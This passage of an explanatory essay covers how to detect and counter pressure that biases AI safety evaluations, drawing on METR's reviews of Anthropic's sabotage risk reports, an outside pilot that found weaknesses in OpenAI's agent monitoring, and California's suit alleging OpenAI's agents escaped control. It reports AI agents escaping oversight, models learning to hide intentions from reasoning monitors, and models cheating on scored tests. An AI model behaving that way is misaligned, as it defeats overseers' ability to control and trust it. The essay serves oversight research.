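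The allegation is still hard to assess. WIRED's sources may have had their own disputes with the company, and people who leave over a policy are likely to be those who dislike it most. Cunningham now works on evaluation methods at METR (METR, *Tom Cunningham*). No outsider has a list of the economic studies that OpenAI's staff proposed, finished or shelved, whereas Turner's team could compare published trials with the FDA's complete list.

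## How pressure that leaves no written order is detected

Investigators who suspect organisational pressure have no written order to find, and they seldom have a complete record like the one Turner's team used for comparison, so they have to look for a pattern across many evaluations. A single lenient verdict could come from pressure, bad luck or good judgement, but a hundred doubtful verdicts are unlikely to lean in the same direction by chance.

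### Repeating the measurement or the marking

Back-checks, in which a second evaluator repeats some of the first evaluator's measurements, are the most direct method. In Gujarat they exposed readings that auditors had made up. The second evaluator must gain nothing by agreeing with the first, and the first must not be able to predict which cases will be repeated. The main difficulty is that what is being measured may change between the two measurements. A factory can run cleaner on one day than on another, and an AI company can update a model before an outsider tests it, so a single discrepancy is weak evidence that the first reading was false. Over many back-checks, ordinary changes should raise the second reading about as often as they lower it, so it is more suspicious if the second readings are consistently higher or consistently lower. A back-check will miss any error that both evaluators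 make, for example if they use the same test and it is too easy.

Blind rescoring repeats only the judgement, using a second marker who reads the original answers without knowing the first score, the threshold or whose product is under test. In the invented example of the tester who reread only the 81 passes and lowered the score to 78, a blind marker would get all 100 answers in random order. If that marker rejected the same three passes but also accepted three of the 19 failures, the score would be 81 again, and the investigators would know that selective rereading had lowered it.

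This method takes little effort, and it can work years later if someone has kept the answers. It can't supply results for a test that nobody ran, and a marker may recognise a model by its style. If the marker is an AI model, it may share the blind spots of the model under test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that Claude Opus 4.5 had done most of the grading in one set of safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for its important reviews, ideally with people checking their verdicts.

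### Results bunched at a limit

When many evaluators measure against the same numerical limit, about as many results should narrowly fail as narrowly pass. Suppose 20 results lie within one point of a limit and 16 of them pass. If each result had been equally likely to fall on either side, 16 or more would pass only 0.6% of the time. Investigators can do this calculation from old records alone.

Bunching can also have an innocent cause, because people aim for limits. If a factory buys just enough filtering equipment, its emissions will really be just below the legal maximum, and an AI company might weaken a dangerous ability until the model falls just short of a threshold. Back-checks can distinguish this from manipulation, since manipulated results will not show the same bunching when someone else repeats the tests. Investigators also can't determine from bunching alone whether evaluators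 invented results, reran tests or rounded generously.

The method has been of little use so far for detecting pressure at AI companies. Few of their thresholds are numerical, and companies often replace a test before enough models have scored close to any one threshold.

### Evaluators with opposite stakes, and the problem of small numbers

Investigators can also compare the conclusions of evaluators who would gain from different answers, as Murrie's team did with forensic experts. Outside an experiment, though, a difference may only reflect whom each side chose to hire. It also doesn't show which side is right, because an outside evaluator whose donors worry about catastrophe may be too strict by as much as an in-house team is too lenient.

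With AI models there is a more basic obstacle, which is that there are not many of them. Suppose in-house teams pass 36 of 40 models (90%) and outside evaluators pass 30 of 40 comparable models (75%). To find out whether chance could explain the gap of 15 percentage points, a statistician first pools the groups, which gives an overall pass rate of 66/80, or 82.5%. The standard error of the difference, its typical size if only chance were at work, is then

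√(0.825 × 0.175 × (1/40 + 1/40)) ≈ 0.085.

Dividing 0.15 by 0.085 gives z ≈ 1.8. If the two groups had the same pass rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 8% of the time (p ≈ 0.08). The usual cut-off is 5%, so a researcher would have to report the difference as not statistically significant. An exact calculation, which suits small samples better, gives about 14%.

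Yet the bias in this example would be serious if it were real. Outsiders fail 25% of the models and in-house teams fail 10%, so the failure rate is 60% lower when the company does its own testing. The data are compatible with anything from a gap of 31 points to in-house teams failing slightly more models than outsiders. Even if the true gap were exactly 15 points, a comparison of this size would reach statistical significance only about 42% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 100 models in each group.

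Having both groups test the same 40 models would help a great deal. For example, in-house teams might pass 36 and outsiders 30. If the only disagreements were six models that the in-house teams alone had passed, the chance of all six falling on the same side would be about 3% (2 × 0.5⁶), assuming each disagreement was equally likely to go either way. If the in-house teams alone had passed eight models and the outsiders alone had passed two, the totals would be the same, but the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 11%.

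Investigators can also find bias where none exists. If they make 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result by chance. They should say in advance which comparison they will make, for the same reason that a tester should decide in advance how often to repeat a test.

### Asking the staff

Detecting pressure from statistical patterns requires many finished evaluations, but a survey can detect it earlier. Boeing's survey of its delegated inspectors recorded perceived pressure two years before the first 737 MAX crash.

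Staff will answer candidly only if they believe nobody can identify them, which is hard to promise a safety team of eight people. A technique called randomised response can protect them. Each person is asked whether they felt pressure and privately tosses a coin, answering "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. No single "yes" shows that the person felt pressure, but the researcher can still estimate the total. If 60% of answers are "yes", about 50 points of that come from the coin, and the remaining 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff felt pressure. The estimate is much noisier than one from a direct question. With 100 respondents, the standard error is about 10 points instead of 4.

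A survey of this kind measures the pressure people feel. Motivated reasoning doesn't feel like pressure, so a very biased team could sincerely report none, while a team that had resisted every hint might report a lot. Asking about events would probably be more useful. An evaluator could say how many times in the past year she repeated a test after an unwelcome result, and how many times after a welcome one. The two numbers could differ even if she didn't think of herself as biased.

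### Comparing plans with reports

Evaluators sometimes write down beforehand which tests they will run and what result would change the decision. Investigators can then check the published report against the plan and ask about every difference. The plan needs a reliable date and enough detail to make departures from it clear. A departure may have a good reason, such as a broken test, so whether the changes tend to favour one outcome matters more than how many there are.

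A dispute over an OpenAI release shows how a vague plan prevents the comparison. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute concerned safeguards in OpenAI's published framework. OpenAI replied that the model did not need them because it lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision. It based this on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, and has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of refusing to admit that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

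An outsider can't settle this by comparing the two documents. The plan depended on an ability that OpenAI could not measure directly, and the verdict of its own experts is the sort of judgement that pressure could affect. METR raised a related objection to Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, which concluded that the model had no dangerous, coherent aims of its own without saying even roughly how much misbehaviour would have contradicted that conclusion.

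### Reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models was very low but not fully negligible. METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team had reviewed drafts and seen evidence that the public version left out. Anthropic released both reviews with the report. Both accepted its risk estimate but criticised parts of the argument. Anthropic said the exercise had led it to change how it trained its models.

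The clearest success in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came from a follow-up question. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, some of them about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, and people who monitor its reasoning will see less. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised sections of its report. The first answer may have been an honest error, but it was also convenient, and Anthropic corrected it only after an outsider asked.

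METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is too few to reveal a pattern. METR also asked about whistleblowing, and Anthropic said it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage, which could mean either that there was nothing to report or that nobody reported it.

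METR had access to the unredacted text, so it could check deletions that other readers could not. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 had five. METR thought that disclosing any of them would harm Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although the company could have released some information from one passage. METR also corrected two labels. One passage marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and another, marked as public safety, also concerned the company's own security. For its next risk report, in April, Anthropic made the text it had redacted available to its Stress-Testing team and to its technical employees more broadly, and said that some outsiders would also receive it. Many people could therefore have noticed a misleading deletion, though most of them worked for the company.

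Reviewing drafts removes evidence as a side effect, because a company that receives a critical draft will fix what it can, and the published review then contains fewer criticisms. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. Anthropic had addressed many of the points, so much of the drop probably reflects real improvement, but readers could not compare the versions. For Opus 4.6, METR published one review of the original report and another of the revised report, with a list of the changes. METR recommends that people read the first review.

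METR learned in private of at least one error by Anthropic that did not favour release. Anthropic told it that an experiment on Opus 4.6's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported, so the mistake had probably made it look more dangerous than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, and slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments. It also noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic had not caught in its assessment.

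Anthropic could still veto publication of the 2026 reviews. However, METR was free to say throughout that it was conducting them, so outsiders could have noticed if one was never published. In METR's pilot assessment of rogue deployments, by contrast, companies could withdraw without the public knowing. METR agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk in both sabotage reviews and in its separate review of automated research. This agreement could mean that Anthropic judges risk well or that METR defers to it. Deference is somewhat less likely because METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in the review of automated research.

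Anthropic's trustees can also request an outside review, but they had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Self-reported and independent scores

An outsider who repeats a company's test can compare the two scores only if both sides used the same model version, surrounding software, number of attempts and marking rules. The marking rules alone can change a result greatly. METR's highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 24 times its lowest, depending only on how METR scored cheating. A twofold gap between a company's score and an outsider's would therefore not by itself prove that pressure had shaped the company's score.

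The direction of the gaps is more informative. A company benefits from high scores on abilities that it advertises and from low scores on dangerous ones. If its staff were just better at getting results out of their own model, they should get higher scores than outsiders on both kinds of test. Higher scores on the first kind and lower scores on the second would be much harder to explain innocently. Each gap has been seen separately. OpenAI's software gave GPT-6 Astra a higher puzzle score than the benchmark's neutral software did, and Anthropic once measured a much lower score than METR on an AI research benchmark. These examples come from different companies and were picked because they stood out, so they don't establish a pattern. Establishing one would require dozens of paired scores from one company, on tests chosen before anyone saw the gaps.

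The outside score may not be fully independent either. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

### The pilot inside OpenAI

Embedded evaluators can look at a company's systems directly instead of relying on its answers. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to try this from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in an exercise separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI employees, and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

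The evaluators found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards as it expanded the system.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. Companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who has seen their code could take that knowledge to a competitor. But under these terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the findings are softer in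 the summary than in the report.

The pilot also examined a technical system, which is easier to test than people's judgement. An evaluator can demonstrate a monitor's weakness by making it fail. To find out whether OpenAI's staff interpret doubtful results in the company's favour, embedded evaluators would need to see draft reports, repeated tests and the results that staff decided to leave out. Working inside the company makes this access possible, if the agreement allows it.

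### Legal discovery

Reviewers see only what a company agrees to show them, but in a lawsuit, discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Even if nobody gave an order to mislead, emails and drafts could show which results staff rechecked, who raised doubts, and how a finding changed from one version to the next.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development before safety. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety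 Failures* notes that no court has ruled on these allegations.

The complaint gives two explanations of what went wrong. It accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public, which is closer to deception than to organisational pressure. The remark about culture is closer to organisational pressure, but the attack cannot prove that such pressure existed, because a company with a cautious culture could also lose control of an experiment. The state would need evidence of how OpenAI's staff made their decisions.

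Little such evidence is public. Before suing OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta sent it a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (IBTimes UK gives October). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Messages to outsiders would reveal little about the company's culture even without redactions. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

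OpenAI disputes that it hides its problems. Its spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour, and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

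His point about other companies has some support. In a suit filed the same month under the same California law, four organisations named Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If every developer has such incidents, they are less likely to be due to OpenAI's own culture and more likely to be due to competition between the companies. Incidents at other companies would not rebut the allegation that OpenAI broke its own rules.

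Lawsuits are generally a poor way to detect sincere bias. They usually follow visible harm, so they miss lenient evaluations that turned out well, and people reading the documents already know which of the many warnings mattered. Each side also searches the documents for whatever helps its case. The California complaint draws partly on incidents that OpenAI itself had disclosed, which may lead other companies to disclose less or keep fewer records. If the parties settle early, the internal documents may never become public.

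## Which remedies have worked in other professions

There is little good evidence about how to remove organisational pressure once it has been detected. *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 publications on conflicts that arise from a researcher's institution. Forty-five recommended ways to manage them, but few had used any study design beyond describing cases. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025) describes a similar gap in biomedical research, where much has been written about disclosure and little or nothing about remedies that might work better. The Gujarat experiment, which combined random assignment, central payment and back-checks, is still unusual because it tested a remedy on working evaluators.

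### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosure leaves the evaluator's stake in place and relies on the audience to correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results of their main experiment, in which 147 students guessed the value of coins in jars. Some acted as advisors and could examine each jar closely. The others saw each jar for about ten seconds, received an advisor's suggestion and earned more for an accurate guess.

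The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisors who, like the people they advised, earned more for accurate guesses suggested $16.48. Those who earned more when the guess was too high suggested $20.16 if their conflict was hidden and $24.16 if they had to disclose it. The people they advised discounted the disclosed advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

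Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors may exaggerate because they expect the audience to discount their advice, or because they feel entitled to exaggerate once it has been warned. The second explanation is called moral licensing.

Because most students undervalued the coins, discounting inflated advice sometimes made their estimates less accurate. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses from detailed information. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those with a disclosed one suggested $255,394. In a direct repeat of this experiment, advisors again gave more biased advice when their conflict was disclosed.

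Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that disclosure improves advice when advisors can refuse the conflict of interest. Their advisors knew how many dots in a grid were filled in and advised people who could see only a small part of it. When advisors had no choice about their pay, disclosure again made the advice worse. In a second experiment, 101 advisors could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Of those whose choice would stay hidden, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% of those who would have to disclose it. Disclosure cut the average exaggeration from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees who guessed within ten dots of the right number rose from 14% to 35%.

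Professional norms also seem to matter. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that working financial and medical advisors typically gave less biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, apparently because disclosure reminded them to put clients first. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) objects that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose.

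The experiments in which disclosure backfired are open to a similar objection, because they don't show how disclosure affects an evaluator who believes her own biased conclusion. In the coin experiment, advisors also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. These estimates were almost the same with disclosure ($16.95) as without it ($16.79), so the extra exaggeration was mostly deliberate. In the dot experiments, the advisors knew the right answer.

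Audiences may also ignore a disclosure. In a randomised trial of about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, some patients received a letter about their doctor's financial ties to industry before their appointment. The letters made patients more aware of these ties but did not measurably change their trust in the doctor.

The evidence for disclosure is therefore strongest where people can avoid a conflict of interest. An evaluator can sell shares or decline consulting work, but a company's own tester cannot avoid the conflict that comes from working for the company.

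### Fixing the analysis in advance

Evaluators who commit to a measure and a method before they see any results have less room to recheck only the results they dislike or to report selectively. Medical researchers do this by registering a trial, which means naming its main outcome in a public database beforehand.

Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been registered in advance.

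Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials could have reported a success, not far from the earlier rate.

But all the trials in the later period were registered and none in the earlier period were, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin rule out some other explanations, such as tougher comparison treatments, but say their design cannot show that registration caused the decline.

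Psychology journals have tried a stricter version called a Registered Report, in which the journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt.

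A plan without such a commitment from the journal seems to do less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 psychology studies that had plans but were not Registered Reports with 193 similar studies that had no plan. The average share of positive results was 69% with a plan and 68% without. The studies with plans did have larger samples, and researchers who volunteer to write a plan may differ from those who don't.

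The amount of detail researchers commit to in advance matters too. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. It found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. Trials that also had a detailed analysis plan showed signs of less p-hacking.

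These results suggest that a plan works when it is specific enough to rule out convenient choices and when someone other than the researcher is committed to publishing the outcome. Such a plan would be harder to write for an AI model than for a heart drug. Deaths and heart attacks remain good measures from one trial to the next, whereas a new model may behave in a way that makes the planned test meaningless. A plan also doesn't correct a weak test that the evaluators chose at the start.

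### Hiding what the evaluator doesn't need to know

Blinding means keeping evaluators from learning which answer somebody wants or which group a case belongs to. It counters both motivated reasoning and deference, because people can't favour the wanted answer if they don't know what it is.

Medicine provides the best measurement of the effect of blinding assessors. In 2012 Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 randomised trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others, judging the same kind of outcome, did not. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36% on average, measured by the odds ratio. Both groups judged the same trials, so differences between patients or drugs are unlikely to explain the gap.

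In forensic science, the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues have shown that irrelevant information can change an expert's verdict. In 2006 they gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. They told the examiners, who did not recognise the prints, that the pair came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

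A larger test, by Dror and Hampikian in 2011, used a DNA mixture from a real rape case. The original analysts knew that another suspect had implicated the man whose DNA they were comparing, and they concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor. Seventeen other analysts examined the same data without this information. One agreed, four called the evidence inconclusive and 12 excluded him. The disagreement is large, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the original analysts may also have used different methods.

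Dror and colleagues proposed a remedy called linear sequential unmasking in 2015. A forensic examiner first analyses the trace from the crime scene and records what it shows and how clear it is. She then sees the suspect's sample. She gets other relevant details later, and the file records any change she makes after receiving them. This order prevents the suspect's print from influencing which features she finds in a smudged print from the scene.

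There is much stronger evidence that irrelevant information biases examiners than that this sequence reduces mistakes in real cases. The sequence also suits fingerprint examination better than designing tests for an AI model, because a fingerprint examiner never needs to know about a confession, while a test designer has to know a lot about the model. It is easier to blind the person who marks the model's answers.

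### Answering for the process

Organisations often try to improve judgement by making people justify their decisions. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this in 1999 and concluded that it helps only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn early that they will have to justify their decisions, and they must not know what their audience wants to hear. The audience must be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached a decision than in whether it produced a particular result.

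A 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw illustrates the last condition. Students allocated a marketing budget, learned that the product they had backed was doing badly, and then allocated more money. Those who expected to be judged on how they decided put less into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on the results. People who must answer for an outcome have a reason to defend their earlier choice, like the auditor who approved a doubtful practice the year before.

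A later experiment, which Tetlock also worked on, had the opposite result. Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Those held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time.

The two results are compatible because forecasters regularly find out whether they were right, while people assessing rare dangers seldom do. Holding those assessors responsible for outcomes would mostly mean asking whether a launch went well. Reviewing their process seems better, though nobody has tested this on safety evaluators. Such a review can also become a formality. NASA's managers could have given a respectable account of how they came to accept damaged O-rings.

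### Rotating auditors

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can serve one client. It is meant to prevent familiarity and to stop small concessions from accumulating. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. American law lets the firm stay but requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to change after five years.

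Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found some of the best evidence for rotation, using Chinese records of the corrections that auditors required before a company could publish its accounts. Auditors required corrections more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. Partners apparently take more care when they know somebody else will soon read their files.

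Compulsory rotation of audit firms may also have drawbacks. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent financial reporting in American companies was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's tenure. A new firm knows less about the client and may miss problems. But most of these companies had changed auditors by choice, and a company with something to hide has a reason to change, so compulsory rotation may be less risky than this finding suggests. Rotation also costs money. When the American government's audit office surveyed large accounting firms in 2003, most expected the first year of a new audit to cost over 20% more.

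On paper, Gujarat already limited plants to three years with the same auditor when auditors were inventing readings. If a plant has to change its auditor but can choose the next one, auditors still have an incentive to please clients. Rotation also requires qualified replacements, and few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models.

### An independent technical authority

Before the Columbia accident, engineers' doubts grew weaker as they passed up to senior managers. The investigation board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority to control the technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. The board wanted to protect safety decisions from deadlines and stop programmes from relaxing their own standards.

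NASA created such an authority under its chief engineer and later reorganised it. Under the new arrangement, in June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off from parts of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely.

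The objectors lost, but their dissent reached the person who made the decision, and he had to give reasons for overruling it. That is a clear improvement on the Columbia briefings, though it is only one case.

The shuttle's later safety record is weak evidence of whether the reform worked. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after Columbia. Even if the risk had stayed at 2 in 113, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been 68%. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so even a longer record could not isolate the authority's effect.

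A company would find this structure harder to copy. NASA's headquarters could fund an office that gained nothing from a launch, but a company's safety budget usually comes from the same revenue that a product launch is meant to increase.

### Training and protected channels for speaking up

In one of the best trials of training people to speak up, Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly divided 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions into two groups. One group attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up and then took part in a simulated operation, while the other did the simulation first. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each did something that called for an objection. The workshop made no statistically significant difference to how the anaesthetists responded.

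The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If training had raised the share of people who spoke up from 50% to 70%, a trial of this size would have detected the change only about 40% of the time. But the Canadian students who wrote about the dangers of obedience were also no more likely to challenge a doctor, so there is little reason to expect much from a single short session. Many of the anaesthetists said afterwards that they had not been sure there was a problem, and a lesson in assertiveness would not resolve that uncertainty.

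Organisations can also give people a safer way to report problems. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation staff have been able to send confidential safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Those who report promptly can avoid some penalties for unintentional violations. The system has collected a very large number of reports, but it was introduced across the whole industry at once, so there is no comparison group for measuring its effect.

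Stubben and Welch (2020) studied internal reporting systems at American companies, using records from a firm that runs them. Companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines. This suggests that having few internal reports is not a sign of a healthy company. The study doesn't prove that reporting systems prevent harm, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits and fines for other reasons.

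Protected channels for raising concerns help people who know they have something to report. An evaluator who has sincerely talked herself out of a doubt will not use one, nor will a colleague who sees only a series of reasonable corrections.

### The remedies compared

The ratings below reflect how well researchers have shown that a remedy reduces bias or error, not how sensible it sounds.

| Remedy | Mechanism it acts on | Strength of evidence |
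|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks | Dependence on the client | Strong for the package, from one large field experiment |
| Blind assessment | Motivated reasoning, deference | Strong in medical trials, limited in forensic casework |
| Detailed plan fixed in advance | One-sided rechecking, selective reporting | Moderate, but weak for registration alone |
| Disclosure of avoidable conflicts | A stake in the answer | Moderate, from laboratory experiments |
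| Disclosure of unavoidable conflicts | A stake in the answer | Mixed, with some harmful effects |
| Accountability for the process | Motivated reasoning, commitment to past decisions | Mixed |
| Rotation | Familiarity, accumulated concessions | Mixed |
| Independent technical authority | Deadlines, drifting standards | Weak, from one organisation without a comparison |
| Training to speak up | Deference | Weak, with no clear effect in the trial described |
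| Protected reporting channels | Fear of retaliation | Weak, from correlations |

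## What AI companies and lawmakers have put in place

Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun giving external evaluators desks, company computers and access to internal systems. These arrangements remove some of the pressures that affected earlier evaluations. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and no law yet in force prevents them from doing so.

### The September pledges

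On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down and proposing that AI companies bring in external evaluators. He said that month that the evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Later in September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord lists independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures but doesn't explain how the evaluations should work.

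*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the private talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

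The companies say they worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a competitor. But the information a company most wants to protect can be the best evidence of danger. A manager deciding whether a paragraph contains a trade secret has a stake in the answer, and can sincerely conclude that it does.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but it can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing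 what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

These terms clearly improve on METR's pilot assessment of February and March. METR's presence at Anthropic is public, so outsiders could notice if no report appeared, and METR no longer depends mainly on the company's answers to a questionnaire.

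Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. SecureBio is therefore judging a company that will decide whether to expand its role, although it is reasonable to test a new partner before sharing more confidential information with it. A balanced policy would state in advance what SecureBio has to do to reach a higher tier, and would not require it to agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

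For a separate study published on 5 November, METR spent 11 weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers must trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. The redactions matter because Anthropic's own threshold involves a doubling of the pace, so a small change in interpretation could change the verdict.

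Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to replicate it and increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep the unredacted evidence from a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality. McCandlish also said that the study began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will apply the new terms.

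### OpenAI's four agreements

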